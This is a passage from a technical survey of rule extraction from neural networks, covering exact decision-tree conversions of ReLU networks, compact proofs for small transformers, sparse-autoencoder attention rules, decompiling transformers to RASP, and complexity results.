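where the W matrices hold the weights and each A matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove that each pattern's region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. The proof follows the steps above. With the pattern fixed, every unit's total is a linear function of the input, so the condition for each unit is a linear inequality.

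### Why many patterns are empty

The example has two empty patterns because the third unit depends on the first two. If both are off, the third unit's total is 1, so it must be on. If only the first is on, the third unit's total is x + y − 1, which is above 1 throughout that region, so it must be on there too.

Patterns can also be empty because the network has few inputs. With one input, each first-layer unit switches on or off at a single point, and ten points cut a line into at most 11 intervals, although ten units have 1,024 possible patterns. With two inputs, each unit switches along a line, and ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces. This saving disappears when the network has at least as many inputs as first-layer units, because every first-layer pattern then occurs somewhere unless some units' weights are linear combinations of others'.

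Solving a linear program shows whether a pattern is empty, by searching for a point that satisfies all its inequalities. Counting the non-empty patterns is much harder. Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, avoids this problem by running the training examples through the network and recording only the patterns they produce. For each new pattern, it stores the linear function and the inequalities, and deletes any redundant inequalities. The table shows how many patterns it found. The last column is for networks trained with a constraint that favours non-negative weights and sets many weights to zero.

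| Task | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Patterns found | With constrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points with two inputs | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

Chu and colleagues attribute the small numbers to later units depending on earlier ones, but that can't fully explain the counts for the images of clothing. Those networks have 784 inputs and eight units in the first layer, so the first layer alone should have 2⁸ = 256 non-empty patterns if inputs can be any real numbers. Some of these patterns may require impossible pixel values. Even so, the counts of 78 and 23 reflect which images were in the training data more than how many regions the networks have.

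### Exact trees

The patterns also fit into a decision tree with one level for each hidden unit. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) build the whole tree and then remove every path whose conditions contradict each other. In the example, the full tree has seven tests and eight leaves. Removing the two empty patterns leaves five tests and six leaves.

They tested the method, EC-DT, on networks with two hidden layers of five units and compared it with C5.0 trees fitted to the networks' outputs. The table below gives averages for each task. In the last task, a network steers a simulated sheepdog that drives sheep towards a target.

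| Task | Rules in exact tree | Rules in C5.0 tree | C5.0 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside or outside a circle | 13 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Skin colour | 29 | 48 | 91.9% |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 9 | 96.5% |
| Satellite images | 81 | 71 | 96.8% |
| Sheepdog | 282 | 1,098 | 92.7% |

The exact trees had 100% fidelity on every task. They can need fewer rules than C5.0 because their tests are weighted sums, whereas C5.0 has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. But each exact rule is longer. On most tasks the exact rules had 9 to 11 conditions each, roughly one per hidden unit, while the C5.0 rules had fewer than three.

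However, the published trees are probably not exact for every input. Nguyen and colleagues pruned them with C5.0's pruning method before counting the rules, and measured fidelity on test data. The breast-cancer data have 30 features, so five first-layer units alone should have 32 non-empty patterns, yet the trees averaged 11 rules. Pruning evidently removed regions that the data did not reach, rather than merging patterns into broader rules, since each rule still had about 11 conditions.

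*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation functions. One example is a network with four hidden units that learned y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. It uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by 0.3 instead of replacing them with 0. The full tree has 16 leaves, but inputs can reach only five of them.

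| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This table is about as good as an exact description can be. Aytekin points out that the uneven boundaries show the network did not learn that x² is symmetric, and that the outer ranges show it becomes less accurate as x moves away from the training data. At x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that the network outputs negative numbers near 0, although x² is never negative.

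Aytekin also claims that any network with any activation function is equivalent to a decision tree. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, this is true but of no practical use, because even a single unit requires infinitely many branches. For ReLUs the tree is finite but can be enormous. He notes that 64 units in the first layer already give 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning.

Two later papers formally prove the equivalence for ReLU networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) covers every feedforward ReLU network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) covers fully connected networks with one output, and uses the resulting tree as a readable program for controlling an agent.

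A network can be more compact than its equivalent tree. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent an oblique decision tree with 2^M leaves. This is possible because all the branches share weights, while an ordinary tree must store separate weights for each branch.

### Rules for categorical inputs

When every input is a category, such as colour or size, conditions on weighted sums can be turned into ordinary rules. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives each unit a list of rules and attaches to each rule the linear function the unit computes when the rule applies. In the paper's small example, a network uses a tomato's colour and size to predict whether it is ripe. The lists for two hidden units combine into two rules for the output: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

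The program works forwards through the layers:

1. For each first-layer unit, search for combinations of feature values that guarantee it is active, and for others that guarantee it is inactive.
2. For each unit in the next layer, combine the rules of all its inputs and add up their linear functions.
3. Search again for the additional feature values that settle whether this unit is active, and continue to the output.

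If p units have lists of n rules each, the second step could produce nᵖ combinations. Lal and Mithal prevent this by ordering the features the same way in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so a program can sort and merge the lists in time roughly proportional to pn log(pn).

The fixed order can also split one simple rule into many. The census task has nine features, and the first eight have 54,432 combinations of values. If the network's answer depended only on the ninth feature, the program would write a separate rule for each of those combinations.

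The networks used to test the method had six units in one hidden layer and three in the next. A rule is "supported" if it applies to at least one training example.

| Task | Possible inputs | All rules | Supported rules | Fidelity of supported rules | Their fidelity where the network errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
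| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists match the network on every input. But these tasks are so small that a program could run the network on every possible input and store the answers compactly in a decision diagram. The income rules are also far too long to be a summary. A list of every distinct combination of features with a high income in the training data would be much shorter, with only 1,793 entries.

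The last column is the most useful to an auditor. On nursery admissions, deleting the 38 rules without support barely affects overall fidelity, but the remaining rules reproduce only about half of the network's mistakes on test data. A simplified version of TREPAN reproduces 87.5% of them. Many of the mistakes seem to be in regions that training examples do not reach.

### RENTT

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made exact trees feasible for larger networks by never building most of the branches. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), works as follows:

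1. Run every example in a data set through the first hidden layer and record which patterns occur.
2. For each of these patterns, multiply the weight matrices to express the next layer's totals directly in terms of the inputs.
3. Add a node to the tree for each pattern, with these weights and the examples that reach it.
4. Repeat for the following layers, extending only the patterns that have occurred. Each leaf holds the linear function for its region.

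EC-DT builds the full tree and prunes it afterwards, so it can run out of memory before pruning starts. Monke and colleagues compared the two programs on three small classification tasks, using a computer with 96 GB of memory. They varied the number of hidden units, x, and fitted a power of x to the results for the larger networks.

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in running time | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 |
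| Growth in memory | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 |
| Projected time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years |
| Projected memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10²³ GB |

The projections for EC-DT are far too low. A full tree for 10,000 units would have 2^10,000 leaves, or about 10^3,010, and 2^x eventually outgrows any fixed power of x. An exponential resembles a power only over a short range. Near x = 27, for example, 2^x grows about as fast as x¹⁹.

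The projections for RENTT also need some caution because they don't account for the amount of data. RENTT's tree can't have more leaves than there are examples, which limits its growth however many units the network has, and the three data sets have only 150, 768 and 1,728 examples. Monke and colleagues also converted a network with 96 hidden units that predicts forest type from 54 features, using a data set of 581,012 examples. That tree has 7,638,684 nodes, whereas their trees for networks with 12 hidden units have between 39 and 398.

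RENTT builds only the branches that its examples visit, so its tree is exact only for inputs that follow those branches. Suppose every example for the network worked by hand has x ≤ y. The second hidden unit is then never active, and RENTT builds a tree with two leaves. This tree is correct for every input with x ≤ y, including inputs not in the data. But it has no branch for x = 3 and y = 2.5, which the network accepts.

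RENTT's tree is an exact conversion only on the regions it contains. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding missing branches when new inputs require them, but this means keeping the original network to supply the weights. Removing only impossible patterns instead would make the tree exact everywhere but take much more time and memory.

They report that each tree is as accurate as its network, but they built the trees from both the training and the test data. This result confirms that the matrix calculations are right, but it can't show how often a new input would reach a missing branch.

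Even so, a missing branch is better than the hidden errors Rudin objected to. The tree either gives the network's own output or has no answer, so the user knows which cases it doesn't cover. The nursery result suggests that an auditor should look closely at those cases.

### Reading an exact tree

Each test in these trees is a weighted sum that can involve every input. In the tree for the forest data, a path can have 96 tests with 54 weights each, so one rule can contain 5,184 numbers, while the whole network has fewer than 6,000 weights and biases. Exact conversion produces a description with over a million nodes, and no single step is easier to understand than before.

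Monke and colleagues themselves call such trees "too complex to understand". They summarise each leaf by its feature effects (the weights of its linear function) and its feature contributions (those weights multiplied by the input's values). At x = 3 and y = 2.5, the hand-worked network's output is 3y − x − 3, so y contributes 7.5, x contributes −3 and the constant is −3. These figures are exact, but they describe only one region and omit the inequalities along the path that place the input in it.

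To interpret a region's linear function, Chu and colleagues drew its 784 weights as a picture. For the boots and bags, the picture highlighted the boot's ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, the pictures were cluttered unless the network had been trained with constrained weights.

An exact tree can also be useful even if nobody reads its rules. It records how many examples reach each region, so it can show where the network has had little training. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks behaved as a single linear function on the data, which suggests the networks were more complex than the task required.

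The costs of the methods compare as follows, for n hidden units.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns | nothing | 2ⁿ patterns | up to 2ⁿ linear programs | every non-empty region | yes |
| OpenBox | a list of regions | training examples | proportional to examples × inputs for a fixed design | one linear function and its inequalities per region found | only in the regions found |
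| EC-DT | a decision tree | 2ⁿ patterns | exponential in n | exponential in n | yes, before pruning by data |
| NN2Rules | a list of rules and linear functions for each unit | combinations of feature values | can be exponential in the number of features | all the lists; up to 12,802 final rules in tests | yes, for categorical inputs |
| RENTT | a decision tree | patterns that occur in the data | about n^1.3 to n^1.5 in tests | about n^1.7 to n^1.9 in tests | only in the regions found |

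### Training the nonlinear units away

Csirmaz's *Interpreting Neural Networks by Reducing Nonlinearities during Training* reduces the number of patterns before listing them. The method uses parametric ReLUs, which have an adjustable slope a between 0 and 1 for negative totals:

f(z) = max(0, z) + a × min(0, z)

When a = 0, the unit is an ordinary ReLU. When a = 1, it outputs its total unchanged, so it no longer divides the input space and its weights can be merged into the next layer's.

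During training, the program adds a small amount to each a after every ordinary adjustment of the weights:

amount = 0.0001 × max(0, −log₁₀(training error) − 2)

The amount is zero until the training error falls below 0.01, so the network can learn the task first. After that, the amount grows as the error falls. If removing a nonlinearity raises the error, the amount shrinks and training can restore the slope. The program treats a unit as linear once a exceeds 0.9995.

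Csirmaz tried this on a network with four inputs, three outputs and 20 hidden units in four layers. The inputs were 0 or 1 with some noise. The first output had to be 1 when exactly one of the first two inputs was 1, the second had to do the same for the other two inputs, and the third had to be 1 when the first two inputs were both 1. Twenty units allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Only two units stayed nonlinear, which left four cases. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, s standing for the sum of the first two inputs and t for the sum of the other two, they come down to this:

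| Output | Sum below 1 | Sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | s | 2 − s |
| Second | t | 2 − t |
| Third | 0 | s − 1 |

Anyone can check these formulas against the task. The method shrinks the exhaustive search but still goes through every pattern of the remaining nonlinear units. It adds no tree or table. It does require control over training, so, like González and colleagues' retraining, it can't explain a network already in service.

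There is very little evidence for this approach. Csirmaz reports only one toy problem, whose known answer two nonlinear units can express, and no results on real data. A harder task may need many nonlinear units, and 30 would allow about a billion cases. *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (2020), which has a related aim, turns a trained deep ReLU network into one with a single hidden layer and then shrinks it, but it offers only preliminary studies and a case study on home-lending data.

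The best indirect support comes from Chu and colleagues' constrained networks. For boots and bags, constraining the weights reduced the number of patterns found from 78 to three, and test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. For coats and pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18, and accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7%. Training can evidently remove many regions with little loss of accuracy on an easy task, but these networks had only ten hidden units each.

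## Rules from transformers (2023–2026)

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no finite list of linear regions. Its attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so its output can curve even where no unit switches on or off. But it reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so it has a finite number of possible inputs of any given length. For a tiny transformer, a program can check all of these inputs. For larger ones, researchers have attached dictionaries of features or rewritten the network as a short program.

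### How attention works

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. A head gives every position up to the current one a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all positions so far

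The attention head then outputs the weighted average of the information it reads from those positions. A layer usually has several heads, followed by a block of ordinary units.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that a position's attention score rises by about 1.24 when its number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one smaller. The head then copies what it reads. For the input 7, 12, 3, 11, roughly 77% of the weight goes to 12 and nearly all the rest to 11.

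| Number | Score compared with 12 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 77% |
| 11 | −1.24 | 22% |
| 7 | −6.18 | 0.2% |
| 3 | −11.12 | 0.001% |

The network outputs 12, which has the most weight. The hardest inputs contain three copies of the number just below the largest. Together, these copies still get less weight than the largest number (3/3.44 = 0.87 times as much). If the network followed this pattern exactly, that one comparison would prove the rule "output the largest of the four numbers" for every input.

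The trained networks follow the pattern only approximately. For example, their scores also depend slightly on position, and they copy numbers below about 7 less reliably.

### Proving a rule with and without checking every input

Four positions with 64 possible numbers each allow 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four positions because they could not feasibly check every input with more positions. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so ten positions allow about 10⁴⁷ inputs. A program that checked a million inputs a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to check them all.

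In the largest-number task, the rule always gives the right answer, so the network's accuracy over all inputs equals the rule's fidelity. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on this accuracy using 102 strategies that depend to different degrees on knowledge of how the network works.

The brute-force strategy runs the network on every input. The "cubic" strategy relies on the network having only one attention head and a direct path around it. The researchers proved that such a network is right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs. These have the same largest and last numbers as the original and contain at most three different numbers. For 5, 9, 2, 7, they include 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length.

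Still shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the worst case for them. Some also replace the full set of attention scores with its main trend, in which the score depends only on the number's size. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Fidelity proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
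| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with only the main trend of the scores | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |

Checking every input gives the exact figure but takes about four million times as many operations as the cubic proof. A subcubic proof takes one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for everything it does not examine. In the real networks, small errors in different weight matrices mostly do not build up. A proof that bounds each error separately has to allow for them building up, so its bound can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They also found that the closer a network's scores were to the main trend, the better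 the guarantee tended to be for a proof of the same length. A proof can therefore be used to measure how faithful an explanation is, as well as to check whether a rule holds.

Compact proofs therefore partly challenge the claim that extraction needs either an added structure or an exhaustive search. They provide a guarantee covering all 16.8 million inputs without running the model on them, but they still require checking every pair or triple of tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are over 10¹⁴ triples. A person must also work out the rule beforehand.

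*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work using the same method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends it for grading explanations, however they were produced. But the original study covers only networks with a single layer and no ordinary units, which are far simpler than language models.

### Concepts spread over several units

Many of the methods in earlier sections write rules about single units, which only helps if each unit stands for a concept. According to the leading view of the past few years, many units in language models do not. A network can store more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units, which is called superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous mixed unit, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

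Suppose two units represent three concepts:

| Subject of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Food | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 1 |

A rule that begins "if unit 1 is on" covers both France and law, so its reader learns little. Rules that test both units separate the three subjects. But with hundreds of units and thousands of concepts, nobody knows in advance which combinations to look for.

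### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that searches for these combinations. It approximates each hidden state x by a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each entry, or feature, has a direction d, which says how much of each unit it uses, and a strength f, which is never negative. A layer of units, usually ReLUs, calculates the strengths from x. Training adjusts the directions and these units to minimise

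reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where λ sets the price of using features. The second term keeps most strengths at zero, so that each hidden state gets a short description.

In the example, a dictionary with the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) describes each subject with one feature. But a text about French food may also turn on both units. The autoencoder would then label the text "law", because the penalty for using one feature is smaller than for using two. The label would be wrong even though the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden state perfectly.

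The dictionaries for a model can also be larger, combined, than the model. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each hidden state, and a widely used dictionary for it has 24,576 features, so the autoencoder needs about 38 million weights. One such dictionary for each of the model's 12 layers would take 453 million weights, while the model has about 124 million.

Even a dictionary of this size is incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time replaced the hidden state at one layer, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This is a rough extrapolation, and newer dictionaries may do better. It still shows why a small reconstruction error can be misleading. Bushnaq points out that a dictionary could miss half the features, or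 even 90%, and the model's error might still rise only slightly.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman and colleagues, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used such dictionaries to write rules for GPT-2 small. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. The researchers wanted rules that come from the model's weights instead. They worked with one attention head at a time:

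1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the head's output, using two billion tokens of web text. These output features are what the rules predict.
2. Take the conditions from the 24,576 features of an existing dictionary for the head's input.
3. For each input feature k, calculate a value score, which measures how much reading k raises or lowers the output feature.
4. For each pair of input features, calculate an attention score, which measures how strongly feature q at the current position draws attention to feature k at an earlier one.
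5. Keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features q with the highest attention scores.
6. Rank the resulting 10,000 pairs and join the best ones with "or".

The two scores come directly from the head's weight matrices W_V, W_Q and W_K:

value score of k = u · (W_V dₖ)

attention score of q and k = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ)

Here u is the direction the autoencoder uses to read the output feature. An exhaustive search would check 24,576² pairs, or about 604 million, for each output feature.

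The simplest rules are skip-grams, which require a specific current token and another specific token earlier in the text. For example, one feature in the first layer is active when the current token is "then" and "If" appears earlier.

Absence rules arise because attention weights must add up to 1. For example, one feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it gets a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but has a value score of about zero, so it takes attention away from "://" and weakens the feature's response.

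Counting rules come from the same competition. Suppose a head pays equal attention to p tokens that each push a feature up by 1 and s tokens that each push it down by 1. Their average effect is (p − s)/(p + s), so the feature is active only when p is greater than s.

To test the skip-gram rules, the researchers sampled 100 features per head and checked whether the rules predicted when each feature was active. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking the pairs by their effect on sample texts, rather than by weights alone, found more of the active cases with fewer rules but gave more false alarms. The rules fitted less well in later layers.

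The test was fairly easy because half the examples were the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it at all. A rule that looked only for "then" would probably do almost as well as the full rule, because few random texts end with that word. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test seldom includes near misses.

Absence rules were common. The paper puts the share of first-layer features with a competing token at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and the share grows in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its competitor. When the researchers added one to four copies of the competing word to the start of a text, the feature grew weaker with each copy. Someone who looks only at strongly activating texts would hardly ever discover such a rule, because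 those texts lack the competing word.

The method leaves a good deal of each head unexplained. It tests one pair of features at a time, but attention depends on all the features at both positions. For instance, "if" may draw attention only when it is close enough to "then". The search also assumes that the features with high value scores are the ones that attract attention, which may not be true. In later layers, the conditions are not about tokens, and tracing them back to tokens requires describing the earlier layers too. The method produces no rules for the ordinary units between the attention layers. The conclusion of each rule is that a numbered feature is active, and someone still has to work out what that feature means.

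### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Rules can sometimes be extracted from a transformer without a dictionary. One alternative is an automaton, as for recurrent networks, but it can be vastly larger than a transformer that recognises the same language. Another is a program in RASP, a language Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 with operations that match what a transformer can do. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a version of RASP in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

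A three-line program can find the most frequent letter in a string. The first line attends equally to every position, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For "banana", the shares are 3/6 for "a", 2/6 for "n" and 1/6 for "b", so the program predicts "a".

The translation starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. It then follows every path this information can take through the network and gives each path its own variable. The resulting program is an exact conversion only if a fixed linear formula can replace the rescaling that transformers apply to their hidden states between steps.

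The exact program is usually very long. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with every layer, and each head compares every variable with every other. A one-layer network produces a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network produces one of 16,201,616. By the same formula, a network with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads would need more than 10³² lines.

Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program without ever writing it out in full:

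1. Replace the rescaling steps with linear formulas.
2. Put an adjustable gate on each connection between parts of the network. Train the gates to close as many connections as possible while the output stays close to the original.
3. Split the surviving connections into individual paths and prune those in the same way.
4. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ready-made ones, such as "the same token" or "the previous position", wherever this does not change the output much.

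The second and third steps are causal tests, because they remove a part of the computation and measure the effect. The researchers count a program as successful if it matches the network on at least 90% of random test strings. To match on a string, the program must give the same answer as the network at every scored position.

Small transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150. Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic and 17 were formal languages. For each task, the network that performed best on the longer strings was kept.

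| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Program recovered | most frequent letter; majority of bits; three interleaved majorities; sorting; counting up; copying or reversing strings without repeats; copying strings without repeated pairs | Tomita 1, 2 and 7; brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep; three others |
| Network handled long strings, but no program recovered | none | Tomita 4; brackets nested up to 3 deep; three others |
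| Network failed on long strings, and no program recovered | copying strings with repeats; parity; addition | Tomita 3, 5 and 6 |

The copying program shows how readable the results can be. Suppose the network has to copy 14, 23, 6, 9 and has written 14, 23 so far. The first step stores the previous token at each position, so the position containing 6 stores 23. The second step finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, 23, and outputs the token there, which is 6. This works only if no token occurs twice.

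For brackets nested up to four deep, the program allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. Because attention produces averages instead of counts, the program compares shares of the tokens so far. Every string starts with a marker, whose share serves as the unit. After "((", the marker makes up 1/3 of the tokens and opening brackets 2/3. Since 2/3 is less than 4 × 1/3, another opening bracket may follow.

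Ten networks with different random starting weights all gave the same program for finding the most frequent letter, and the same happened for finding the majority of bits. This is good evidence that each program reflects something the networks have in common. Only one of ten networks handled long strings in the counting task, and only that network gave a program.

A recurrent network can solve parity with two states, but the best transformer was only 94% accurate on short strings and 63% on the longest. The query method easily recovered Tomita 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, from a recurrent network. The transformer for this language was perfect at every length tested, but Huang and colleagues could not turn it into a program, because replacing the rescaling steps changed its answers.

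When the method fails on a network that can't handle long strings, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the network, which probably relies on tangled shortcuts. Their data largely support this, but the link isn't strict. In the experiment with different starting weights, two networks for interleaved majorities yielded programs even though neither could handle long strings. Another six networks were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it. When the researchers required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became simple enough to translate, so good performance does not guarantee a simple program. The method usually fails on the networks that go wrong, which are the ones an auditor would most want explained.

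Even the successful programs are not always easy to read. Ready-made operations replaced only 34% of the attention steps, 30% of the output steps and 19% of the steps done by ordinary units. For the rest, the reader has to inspect tables of numbers. The pruned programs also match the networks on only about 95% of test strings on average, and nothing marks the strings on which they differ.

The exact translation is a form of exhaustive search because it lists every path. The practical version avoids the full list, but it adds gates and retrained units and is not exact.

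| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force proof | nothing | all vᵏ inputs for v tokens and k positions | 2⁴⁷ operations for v = 64 and k = 4 | a running count | yes |
| Compact proofs | simplified weight matrices | pairs or triples of tokens | 2²¹–2²⁵ operations for the same network | tables of scores for pairs of tokens | a proved minimum, not the exact figure |
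| Attention rules | dictionaries of 24,576 input and 2,048 output features | 10,000 pairs of features per output feature | training on two billion tokens per head, plus ranking | about 38 million weights per input dictionary | no |
| Full RASP translation | nothing | every path through the network | exponential in depth | 16,201,616 lines for four layers of four heads | yes, if the rescaling is linear |
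| Pruned RASP program | gates and retrained units | connections, then surviving paths | repeated training runs | the surviving paths | no, at least 90% of strings must match |

### Does a dictionary describe the model or itself?

Kolen complained in 1994 that one can extract an automaton from any recurrent network, whether or not the network works like one. Sparse autoencoders face a similar complaint. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper cites work showing that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so the apparent meaning must come from the texts, the dictionary or the person reading the results.

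This shows that a plausible feature is weak evidence, though not that features from trained networks are meaningless. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. For attention rules, an obvious comparison would be an untrained network, but Friedman and colleagues do not report one. Their experiment with added words is better evidence because it changes the input and measures how the trained head responds. However, they still measure that response by the strength of a feature that the autoencoder defined.

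The "twitter" rule shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The researchers note that it resembles feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several entries. The head does attend to "twitter", but a different dictionary might have a single feature for all web addresses, and the exception would then disappear from the rules. The RASP programs are less open to this objection because their basic variables are tokens and positions, which nobody had to learn from the model.

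In 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire questioned whether dictionaries are needed. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed units. He blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, for the mixed units in the early image model that had persuaded many researchers. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He believes that most units are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

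If he is right, rule extraction could return to single units and do without the dictionary. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is indirect. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion study from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised a language model's error by only 2.9%. This suggests that few units matter at any one moment, but each could still have several meanings. In a layer of 3,000 units, the other 8% would still be 240 units, and a rule would have to account for how they combine. The study also reports that most units have only one role and that automatically written descriptions predict when they fire. This is stronger support, but a description in ordinary language is not yet a rule that a program can check on every input.

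### The retreat from complete accounts

Even some very small networks are hard to explain fully. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on an algorithmic task. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, but failed. For comparison, the networks that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 weights. The difficulty evidently depends on a network's size, its task, and how strictly one defines "understanding".

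Two of the largest research groups have changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

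Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. This is significant because the team did much to develop sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't prove that such an account is impossible. The team also changed direction because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside them, and because investigators increasingly need to explain particular cases of bad behaviour.

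The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this approach, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a translation can describe what a model seemed to be doing in one case, but it does not specify, as a rule does, what the model will do whenever a stated condition holds.

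## What has been proved about the cost (1996–2026)

The previous sections describe the work that particular methods require, and a better method might avoid it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to prove how much work any method would need. They have shown that several parts of rule extraction are hard in the worst case, but nobody has proved that these parts require exhaustive search.

### Four tasks and three classes of problem

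It helps to separate four tasks:

- finding a short set of rules for a network;
- checking whether a given rule holds;
- counting a network's linear regions;
- writing the finished description down.

Checking a rule can be easy even when listing every rule is infeasible. For example, a unit that fires when at least half of its 50 inputs are true has too many plain rules to write down, but anyone can check one of them by adding up a few weights.

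Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in the class P if some program always solves it in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. The best-known problem that seems harder than this is 3-SAT, which asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

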